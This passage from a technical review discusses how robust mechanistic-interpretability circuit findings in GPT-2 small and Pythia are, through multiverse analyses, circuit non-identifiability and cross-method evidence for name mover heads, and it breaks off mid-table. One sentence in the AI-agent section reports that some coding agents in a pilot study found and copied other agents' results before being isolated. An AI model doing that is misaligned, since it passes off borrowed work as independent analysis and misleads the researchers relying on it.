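Such counts are hard to judge by eye because all the analyses use the same data and tend to agree. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The near-unanimous direction of the estimates was also consistent with chance (p = 0.16). By contrast, the finding that employers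 call back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and fewer than one in 500 shuffled datasets produced at least that many significant results.

### A case with twelve combinations

Suppose a researcher claims that one head in GPT-2 small helps to produce "Mary", and will count the claim as supported if removing the head lowers the score by at least 10%. The multiverse takes six steps:

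1. List the choices. Here they are three replacement values for the head's output (zero, its average at each position, or its value on a corrupted sentence), two scores (the logit difference or the probability of the correct name) and two sets of prompts (one sentence template or fifteen). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.
2. Justify each option. All three replacement values are in common use. The logit difference isolates the choice between the names, while the probability is closer to what a user would see. One template is easier to control, and fifteen cover more of the task.
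3. Drop invalid combinations. An average at each position makes no sense across fifteen templates, because the same position may hold a name in one and a verb in another. This removes two combinations.
4. Run the remaining ten.
5. Put the results in order beside the choices that produced them.
6. Test the whole set against a null.

With invented results, step 5 might give the following specification curve, turned on its side:

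| Drop in score | Replacement value | Score | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Corrupted | Probability | Fifteen |
| 6% | Corrupted | Probability | One |
| 8% | Average | Probability | One |
| 12% | Corrupted | Logit difference | Fifteen |
| 14% | Average | Logit difference | One |
| 16% | Corrupted | Logit difference | One |
| 19% | Zero | Logit difference | Fifteen |
| 22% | Zero | Logit difference | One |
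| 27% | Zero | Probability | Fifteen |
| 31% | Zero | Probability | One |

Seven of the ten analyses support the claim. The other three all measure probability and replace the head's output with something other than zero. A researcher who started with zero ablation, the logit difference and one template, and then changed only one of these settings in each further analysis, would have found support for the claim every time.

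The 70% depends on which options are on the list, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. Adding a second probability-based score would lower it without any change in the network. The pattern is more useful than the percentage because it shows that probability and zero ablation interact, which the researcher should then try to explain.

For step 6, the researcher could run the same ten analyses on each of the other 143 heads. The original head's median drop is 15%. If only two other heads have a median that high, the original head stands out (p = 3/144, or about 0.02), but if forty do, the ten analyses would have supported a similar claim about many heads.

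### Mahale's multiverse

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software would report the same thing. Mahale varied seven analysis choices for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, including the discovery objective, the evaluation metric and the random seed, and registered the plan before the main run. One of the software library's seven discovery objectives did not run on the library's standard task, which reduced the 18,480 planned specifications to 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim.

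Circuits with slightly different edges might lead to the same report, so Mahale needed a way to decide whether two circuits support the same claim. Mahale used code with a fixed rule, rather than a language model, to convert each circuit into a structured statement of its approximate size and the layers it lies in. Two specifications disagree if their circuits produce different statements.

By this test, 73.2% of all pairs disagreed. The most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of the specifications. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one located the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

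With this many specifications, the disagreement rate is practically

F = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of specifications that give statement c. Two equally common statements would give a rate of 50%, and four would give 75%. The observed rate is therefore about what one would expect if analysts chose at random among nearly four different accounts of the same behaviour.

The contradiction between the early-layer and late-layer statements may be less serious than it looks, because both could be partly right. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads in early layers mark the repeated name and heads in late layers copy the other one. If the mechanism spans the network, a statement that names only one group of layers will depend on which edges the analysis keeps. A reader who saw only one statement would still be misled.

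### What produces the disagreement

The metric had more influence than any of the other six choices, but when Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Standardizing the metric alone would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Circuit size matters more. The other settings and a threshold rule determined how many edges each circuit kept, so size was not one of the seven choices. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% were at one of those two extremes. Since the statement mentions size, a very small circuit and a very large one will usually produce different statements whatever the mechanism. Among pairs of equal size, the disagreement rate was 27.5%, or 27.1% when Mahale also removed size from the statement. Only about a fifth of all pairs have equal size, so the headline figure mostly reflects comparisons between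 circuits of different sizes.

However, 27% understates how often informative circuits lead to different statements. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, and random circuits of those sizes also led to only one. Circuits that large touch every part of GPT-2 small, so the rule can't distinguish between them. Without them, about 45% of equal-sized pairs lead to different statements.

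The comparison with random circuits shows how misleading pooled figures can be. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the random circuits disagreed less than the discovered ones, which would suggest that circuit discovery is worse than chance. The breakdown by size gives a different picture:

| Edges | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
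| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges agree more often than random circuits of the same size, so the searches find something about where the behaviour lies. At 500 to 2,000 edges, discovered circuits agree less often than random ones, because random circuits of those sizes spread over the whole network and nearly always lead to the same statement. Discovered circuits concentrate in particular layers, which vary with the settings. When each size is weighted by its number of pairs, the overall agreement rate is 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, the reverse of the pooled result.

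Mahale bases the conclusion that the circuits are not interchangeable on their kappa of 0.015. Kappa did not exceed 0.047 at any single circuit size, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their edges.

The intermediate circuit sizes provide the best evidence for that conclusion, and kappa was close to zero there too. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of sentences, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. Circuits that are effectively guessing will make unrelated errors, so we learn little from them about how GPT-2 small does the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

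Mahale had also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. In the pooled data, 73% of the statements disagreed but only 40% of the answers did, a gap of 33 points. At six of the ten sizes the gap was below 10 points, and at five of those six the behaviour differed more than the statements did. Mahale reported the pooled result, as the plan required, and published the breakdown by size beside it.

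### A criterion for official filings

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes how the system reaches its decisions. Annex IV of the Act sets out what the documentation must contain. Mahale regards mechanistic interpretability as the obvious source of such evidence and proposes a test, called filability, for any claim that a provider derives from a circuit:

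1. Declare every analytic choice and the options that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the rule that turns circuits into claims, as code that always gives the same output for the same circuit.
3. Run the specifications, then calculate the share π* that gives the commonest claim and the disagreement rate F.
4. Accept the claim at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α.
5. Report π*, F, the share of analyses discarded for each option, and a breakdown of every pooled figure.

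If the regulator tolerated 5% disagreement, at least 95% of the specifications would have to give the same claim. In Mahale's study, only 41.1% of specifications gave the most common claim (π* = 0.411), so it would pass only if the regulator tolerated 59% disagreement.

This criterion would spare regulators from having to decide which metric or ablation is correct. But it measures only agreement, and analyses can agree because they share an error. A provider can also raise π* by listing many near-duplicate options that give the answer it prefers.

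Vague claims pass this criterion most easily. A provider who declared in advance that only circuits of 5,000 edges or more were defensible would have found perfect agreement in Mahale's data, with π* equal to 1, because every circuit of that size, even a random one, gives the same statement. One remedy would be to require that random circuits of the same size fail the test. Regulators would also have to check whether the list of options was complete, which requires some of the technical judgement that the criterion is meant to spare them.

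### How far the result reaches

The study covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale does not predict whether disagreement would rise or fall in a larger model, which has more layers and components. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared. It uses the same grid, but with three seeds instead of five, and the criteria for replication and refutation were set in advance. A second task was also designed but not run.

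More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim, and the losses were uneven, so some metrics are better represented than others among the 7,561 that did. The 73.2% therefore describes only those 7,561, and a library with fewer failures could give a different figure. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report which combinations of choices make a computation fail, because published papers usually leave this out.

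Mahale describes the measured disagreement as a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, such as a recent method called optimal ablation. This doesn't follow, because adding the missing options would reduce the disagreement if they mostly led to the most common statement.

The disagreement rate also depends on the author's rule. The rate would have been almost zero if the rule had recorded only whether a circuit contains attention heads, and nearly 100% if it had listed every edge. Publishing the rule lets others criticize it, but doesn't show that its categories are the ones a regulator or engineer needs.

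The grid weights every combination of options equally, but analysts tend to prefer a few popular ones, so the 73.2% is not the probability that two analysts would disagree in practice.

### Equivalent choices, worse choices and different questions

Psychologists have debated whether running every defensible analysis is a good idea. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that many multiverses mix interchangeable options with options that are worse or that answer a different question. The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a multiverse has five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 specifications makes all the better choices.

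Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data in which inflammation contributes to depression with a standardized effect of 0.20. A multiverse of 1,216 specifications gave effects from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant. Anyone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect. Many specifications relied on a single poor measure of inflammation. Others controlled for fatigue, which in the simulation is a result of both inflammation and depression, and controlling for a shared result distorts the relation between its causes. When they kept only the justified options, six specifications remained, all significant, with a median effect of 0.15.

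Every analysis in a small multiverse can also be wrong. Under the assumption that fatigue is instead a step by which inflammation causes depression, the six resulting specifications all gave an effect of about zero. The data alone could not distinguish the two assumptions.

They recommend that researchers sort each decision into one of three types before running anything. Applied to circuits, the types might look like this:

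| Type | Relation between the options | Possible example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Practically equivalent | Two random samples of prompts from the same templates | Run them in one multiverse |
| N | One is better, or they answer different questions | Logit difference between two names, or change in the whole output distribution | Choose the one that fits the claim, or run separate multiverses |
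| U | Unclear | Replacing a head's output with an average, or with a value from a corrupted sentence | Explore them separately and look for the reason if they differ |

Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise the spread of results partly reflects differences in what is being estimated. For example, zero ablation and patching from corrupted sentences measure different effects, so the different circuits they give may both be correct.

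In defending large multiverses, Steegen et al. accept that options need not be exactly interchangeable, but want to include every plausible one and leave out only clearly inferior ones. Readers with a reason to prefer one option can then look at the results for that option. Simonsohn and colleagues also expect experts to disagree about which specifications belong. They think the specification curve shows whether a dispute comes from that disagreement or from the few analyses each side happened to report.

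Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multicurious* that which analyses belong in a multiverse depends on its purpose. A "defensible" multiverse includes every analysis that could pass peer review on its own, and is suited to estimating how much published results might vary. A "principled" multiverse keeps only equivalent analyses, and is suited to testing whether one particular effect is robust. They also recommend judging combinations of options as a whole, since two options that are reasonable separately may not work together.

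This distinction largely determines what Mahale's study can support. A regulator who receives a filing has to consider any analysis that a competent provider might have chosen, so a defensible multiverse is appropriate, and the disagreement is a problem for the filing. But the 73.2% does not show that a precisely stated claim about GPT-2 small is fragile. To test such a claim, a researcher would fix the metric, replacement value and circuit size to suit it, then vary only the choices that should not affect the result.

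The researcher still decides which options count as equivalent, and could do so with the result in mind. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (Heyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving this decision to a group of independent experts. Linde and colleagues suggest a small multiverse of the most important combinations, registered in advance. This would also make the method practical for large models, where each circuit search can take a lot of compute.

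### Multiverses run by AI agents

AI agents have reduced the human labour involved. In a pilot study reported in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 coding agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas a comparable study with people had taken 343 researchers an estimated 27 years of combined work.

The agents disagreed, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. For one hypothesis, whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of estimates. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. In early trials, before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents, some had found and copied others' results.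 Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence unless they work separately, and even then they may share the tendencies of the model they run on. The agents also explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams.

Gao and Xiao then divided the work among four agents. The first lists the choices behind a published paper, and the second judges which options are valid before anyone has computed a result. The third runs the valid combinations, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten papers from a management journal. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. The direction of the published effects mostly held, but their statistical significance often did not. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

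These costs are for statistical analyses of existing datasets. For circuits, agents could list the options, write the code and check it, but the searches would still need the same computing power. The list of options may also still be incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note that in an earlier study of AI analysts, about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from the agents' work did not fit the researchers' prepared list of choices. Balaji and colleagues' software instead extracts the decisions from the analysis code, including those the written report never mentions, and asks a person to settle doubtful cases. Applying this approach to published circuit-discovery code could reveal choices that Mahale's seven categories missed.

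## Interpreting disagreement between circuits

A researcher who runs every defensible analysis and gets several different circuits still has to decide what the differences mean. There are at least four possibilities:

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Estimation noise: there is one circuit, and each search finds it imprecisely | Circuits overlap more as the researcher adds prompts and replaces estimates with exact patching |
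| One mechanism drawn in several ways: some edges can stand in for others | Overlap stays low, but the circuits share their main heads and work on each other's inputs |
| Several mechanisms at once | Each circuit works alone, and disabling one leaves another running |
| No privileged mechanism: the computation is spread over many interchangeable parts | New searches keep finding new circuits, with no common core |

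More data would cure estimation noise but not non-identifiability, in which several circuits fit equally well.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They tried the two strategies interpretability researchers generally use.

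One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subgraph as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate to match each neuron, but often more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0 as "on", it is an OR gate, but if we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. The later neurons rule out some readings, but each circuit still had 536 consistent interpretations on average.

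The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two of 56 possible algorithms. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

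As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Keeping only the sparsest explanations still left more than one.

Some of this variety is trivial, because adding an idle edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Many of the 85 may therefore be padded versions of a few. XOR also has only four input combinations (Méloux and colleagues added noise to them), so it is a weak test of whether two explanations differ. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so the counts for small networks may not carry over to it. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones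 still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. But someone who claims that the network computes "A or B, but not both" rather than the alternative needs more evidence than these criteria provide.

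### Searching for a second circuit

Nobody can list all the subgraphs of GPT-2 small, but a researcher can search for one that differs from a circuit already found. Chen and colleagues did this with a method that gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e. The sigmoid function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Training minimizes

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

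The first three terms reward a circuit for doing the task alone, for being small, and for being necessary, so that the rest of the model fails without it. The last term penalizes reuse:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges of earlier circuits

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. For indirect object identification, this gave the two fully accurate circuits described earlier, whose 4.1% overlap is about twice the chance level. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

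Circuits can also differ without the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran the search without it 20 times from different random starting points, and only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20. They concluded that the circuits have no common core, but requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is a harsh test, because an edge that each run selects with a probability of 90% would pass only 12% of the time. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would cover about 15,000 edges, more than twice as many as these did, so the searches were concentrated in a limited part of the network.

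Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on counting. They assume each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If the range of possible sums is divided into small cells and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell and give nearly the same logits. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have little overlap. If the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin, small differences in the logits will not change its answer.

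This argument is weaker than it seems. Two circuits in one cell agree with each other but may both disagree with the model, so the theorem has to assume separately that they are close to it. The assumption that effects are additive is also doubtful for circuits that leave out 96% of the edges. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The theorem counts the output of each head or MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. With 1,000 cells for each prompt's logit difference, 16 prompts produce more cells than circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds.

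### Found or constructed?

Choosing among 32,491 edges by gradient descent is a kind of training, so a search that rewards difference between circuits might assemble one that can do the task but the intact model does not use. Backup heads take over only after the model is damaged. Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits, by contrast, are active in normal operation, though their own measurements give some reason to doubt this.

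If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, removing one should leave the other working. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. There are two possible explanations, and neither fits independent mechanisms. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

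The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, and the wiring suggests that it does so by counting names. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. Only the value input of this head is connected, so it must attend equally to all positions. Wang and colleagues had identified it as one of the two heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. This would favor "Mary", the correct answer, even though the head works against the correct answer in the intact model.

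Chen and colleagues used the three edges to test whether any part of a circuit is indispensable. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, since removing one edge already stops whatever flows along the chain. The further drop in accuracy must come through other connections of the same components.

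When they banned all three edges, their search no longer found an accurate circuit for the whole task. It did find accurate circuits when they split the task into sentences that put the repeated name first and sentences that put it second. But the split makes the task easier because the correct name is always in the same place within each group, so a circuit could copy the first or second name without detecting which one is repeated. Success on the separate groups is therefore weak evidence that the three edges are unnecessary for the original task.

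The scoring rule also affects how much circuits overlap. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. The lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 0.064 to 0.340 under the stricter rule. They suggest that the stricter rule keeps edges unrelated to the task. Another possible explanation is that the looser rule accepts circuits that reach the right name in a way the model does not.

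One useful control would be to run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights, which would show how easily the search can build a circuit in a model that has learned nothing. Another would be to swap the information carried by one circuit's edges while the rest of the model runs normally, which would show whether the intact model responds to those edges.

### Different edges, same performance

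Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in their copying task were, and did not search for differences. They used four frequency ranges and a mixed control, with three samples of each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 across the five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialized, especially in larger models. All five conditions shared 66% of edges in the smallest model and 15% in the largest.

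Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the structural differences affected performance. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges from one condition's circuit raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition's inputs and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% as large as the gain on the circuit's own condition. They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains equal the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits. The added edges therefore probably include some that two, three or four conditions share, which would make the gain on other conditions less surprising.

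A looser core, made up of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Most of the variation between circuits therefore seems to involve edges that are not needed. An independent importance score supports this, since edges found in only one condition scored close to or below the cut-off for inclusion.

These comparisons keep only the selected edges. The looser component-level test described earlier would raise the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, and could make circuits with different connections look equivalent.

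To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, with the first token determining which rule applied. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

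The tests can therefore detect a mechanism that works only under some conditions, but they cannot rule out two mechanisms that both work under all conditions, because both would transfer perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish whether the model contains several independent pathways, and say that finding out would require disabling several circuits.

They also replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from an input in another frequency range. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other input at least 94% of the time, nearly the same rate as for swaps within one range. But the best layer for this swap was usually near the end of the network, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but it gives less evidence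 about how the model computed it.

### The conflict with Mahale

Mahale cites the near-zero kappa in reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that interchangeable circuits should fail on the same inputs. But kappa was also near zero for Pythia circuits from the same frequency range, and only 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different ranges. The two papers disagree mainly about what a low kappa means, and they studied very different circuits.

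| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy one word, with thousands of possible outputs | Choose between two names |
| Search | Remove edges one at a time | Rank edges by gradient-based scores |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Seven analysis choices, including the ablation and metric |
| Circuit size | About 400 to 4,000 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% in models above 70M | 51–95%, depending on size |

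The search method may matter a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with integrated gradients and kept as many as their own search had kept. The resulting circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy. A low kappa between such circuits would mean little, as with Mahale's smallest circuits.

Kappa is also meaningful only if both circuits are scored on the same prompts. In Mahale's grid, the random seed selects the prompts, and there are two prompt variants, so only about a tenth of the planned pairs share both a seed and a variant. If Mahale scored each circuit on its own prompts, kappa would be close to zero regardless of how the circuits behaved. The same problem could affect the Pythia circuits from one frequency range, since each sample had its own test inputs.

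Even on shared inputs, a low kappa can come from noise. Edges outside the circuit carry activations from corrupted sentences, and an unlucky choice of sentence can cause an error unrelated to the circuit. To measure this noise, researchers can run one circuit twice on the same prompts with different corrupted sentences and calculate kappa between the two runs. If that kappa is 0.2, they shouldn't expect a higher one between two different circuits.

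Pythia-160m would be a good model for an experiment to settle the dispute, because Mahale already plans a replication on it and Bayat Makou and colleagues have already studied it. The experiment would run both search methods on both tasks, first varying only the prompts and then varying the ablation and metric too. It would compare only circuits of similar size that keep, say, 90% of the model's accuracy, and score them all on the same inputs. If kappa stays near its ceiling throughout, the circuits are probably interchangeable. If it stays near the ceiling when only the prompts vary but drops when the ablation and metric vary too, each paper's conclusion holds for the kind of variation it studied. A kappa well below the ceiling in both cases would favour Mahale.

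### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers can also agree on where a computation happens but disagree about the algorithm. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers that took a third study to resolve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examined small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. It concluded that the networks use the group's representations, which are matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group.

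*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) then brought the two accounts into one framework. Lan and colleagues say this showed that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. They use the case to argue for a public platform where researchers can record replications, criticisms and negative results as they arise.

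Two circuits can agree at one level of description and disagree at another. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on a group operation from different seeds used the same general algorithm but different representations of the group. Whether two of these networks work "the same way" depends on whether the researcher compares their algorithms or their representations.

### Four tests for disputed circuits

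Suppose two analyses of GPT-2 small return different circuits for producing "Mary". A researcher can test them in four ways:

1. **Transfer.** Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, keeping only the selected edges. A failure suggests that the circuits are specialized for different sentences.
2. **Interchange of activations.** In the intact model, replace only the activations carried by one circuit's edges with values from a sentence that has a different answer. If the output does not move towards that answer, the model probably does not rely on the circuit. The swap should take place in layers before the answer appears.
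3. **Shared core.** Find the edges that appear in most circuits, and compare their accuracy with that of equally many random edges. Then remove the core from the full model, remove each circuit separately, and remove both circuits together. If only the last of these destroys the behaviour, the model probably has two routes.
4. **Equivalence of algorithms.** Choose inputs on which the proposed algorithms give different answers. If the three-edge circuit counts names, for example, it should have little preference when both names occur twice. In Wang and colleagues' test of this kind, the full model still chose the correct name 77% of the time.

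The last test requires a description of each algorithm, which researchers often lack. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare two models without such a description. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, both outcomes should be equally likely. Their score, congruity, is 1 when this comparison cannot distinguish the models and 0 when it always can.

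Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

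Nobody has yet shown that the score can separate two circuits within one model. A researcher could treat each circuit as a model of its own, with everything else ablated, but both would receive the same token embeddings and might look similar for that reason. The method also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, which the two analyses disagree about. The researcher would therefore have to calculate the score twice, once with variants made from each circuit, and check that the conclusion stays the same.

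## Combining different kinds of evidence for one mechanism

Different circuit searches often use the same prompts and score, so researchers can make a stronger case for a claim by also testing it with methods that work differently. Most claims about a language model can be tested with at least five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Typical error | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on designed inputs | Several mechanisms would give the same answers | The model relies on a shortcut, such as the order of the names |
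| Patching | The replacement changes more than the property under study, or its effect takes a route the model does not normally use | The component is active during the behaviour but does not contribute to it |
| Weight analysis | It shows what a component could do, not what it does on these inputs | The result comes from the choice of corrupted sentences |
| Learned dictionary | Its latents may describe patterns that the model does not use | The component carries a different property from the one the researcher named |
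| Steering | A strong push can produce the behaviour in an unnatural way | A probe can read the property, but later layers ignore it |

One method can also test an assumption behind another method. Jacob Stegenga, in a chapter of the volume by Soler and colleagues, follows the philosopher Kent Staley in calling this "security" and distinguishes it from robustness. For example, researchers who interpret the result of patching a head assume that later components still work normally afterward. They can test this assumption by recording those components' activations, although the recordings provide no direct evidence about what the head does.

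### Looking for the name movers

Several groups have looked for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The claim is that at the end of the sentence these heads attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

Wang and colleagues began with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, so the effect could not pass through another head. Doing this for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. Doing it for head 10.7 or 11.10 increased the difference, so these two "negative name movers" work against the correct answer.

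They then observed the heads without intervening. The name movers gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average. The more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues analyzed the heads' weights without using corrupted sentences. An attention head multiplies whatever it attends to by a fixed matrix. They took the activations at name tokens, applied each head's matrix as if the head attended to nothing else, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head.

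Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, the search that removes edges one at a time, and tried it on this task. One run kept nine heads, including name movers, and all nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Nine heads drawn at random would all fall within those 26 about once in 18 million draws. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used a method that splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the network. It reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original analysis.

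| Method | Heads found | Heads missed or questions left open | Overlap with the original patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 | The backup heads, until the name movers were removed | – |
| Weight analysis | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names; 10.7 and 11.10 do the reverse | Whether the heads attend to names in this task | Same model, but no corrupted sentences and no logit difference |
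| ACDC, high threshold | Nine heads, all in the published circuit | Both negative heads | Same kind of corrupted sentences, one of the same templates, different score |
| ACDC, low threshold | The negative heads as well | Whether extra heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 belong | The same |
| Contextual decomposition | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; both negative heads; backups 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 | The other five backup heads | Same kind of corrupted sentences, and partly the same steps of analysis |
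| Sparse autoencoders | No separate list of heads | Whether a dictionary would identify the name movers unaided | The published circuit serves as the reference |

The last row adds little support. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses the known circuit to judge dictionaries, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose the task partly because earlier work on the circuit allowed a comparison. When a dictionary does well by the circuit's standard, that is evidence for the dictionary. To get evidence for the heads, a researcher could train an autoencoder on every head's output over ordinary text, then ask someone who doesn't know the published circuit to pick out the heads whose latents stand for individual names.

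A steering test should intervene before the name movers, because adding a name's output direction at the last layer would raise that name's logit regardless of what the heads do. The researcher could add the signal that normally marks "Mary" as the repeated name to the name movers' input. If the account is right, the heads' attention should shift from "Mary" to "John", and so should the model's output.

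### How much of the agreement is shared method

All three searches used sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted inputs. Two of them also shared a researcher, Arthur Conmy, who worked on both the original study and ACDC. Conmy and colleagues varied the replacement value and the score, and measured how well ACDC recovered the published circuit each time.

| Replacement value | Score | AUROC, edges | AUROC, components |
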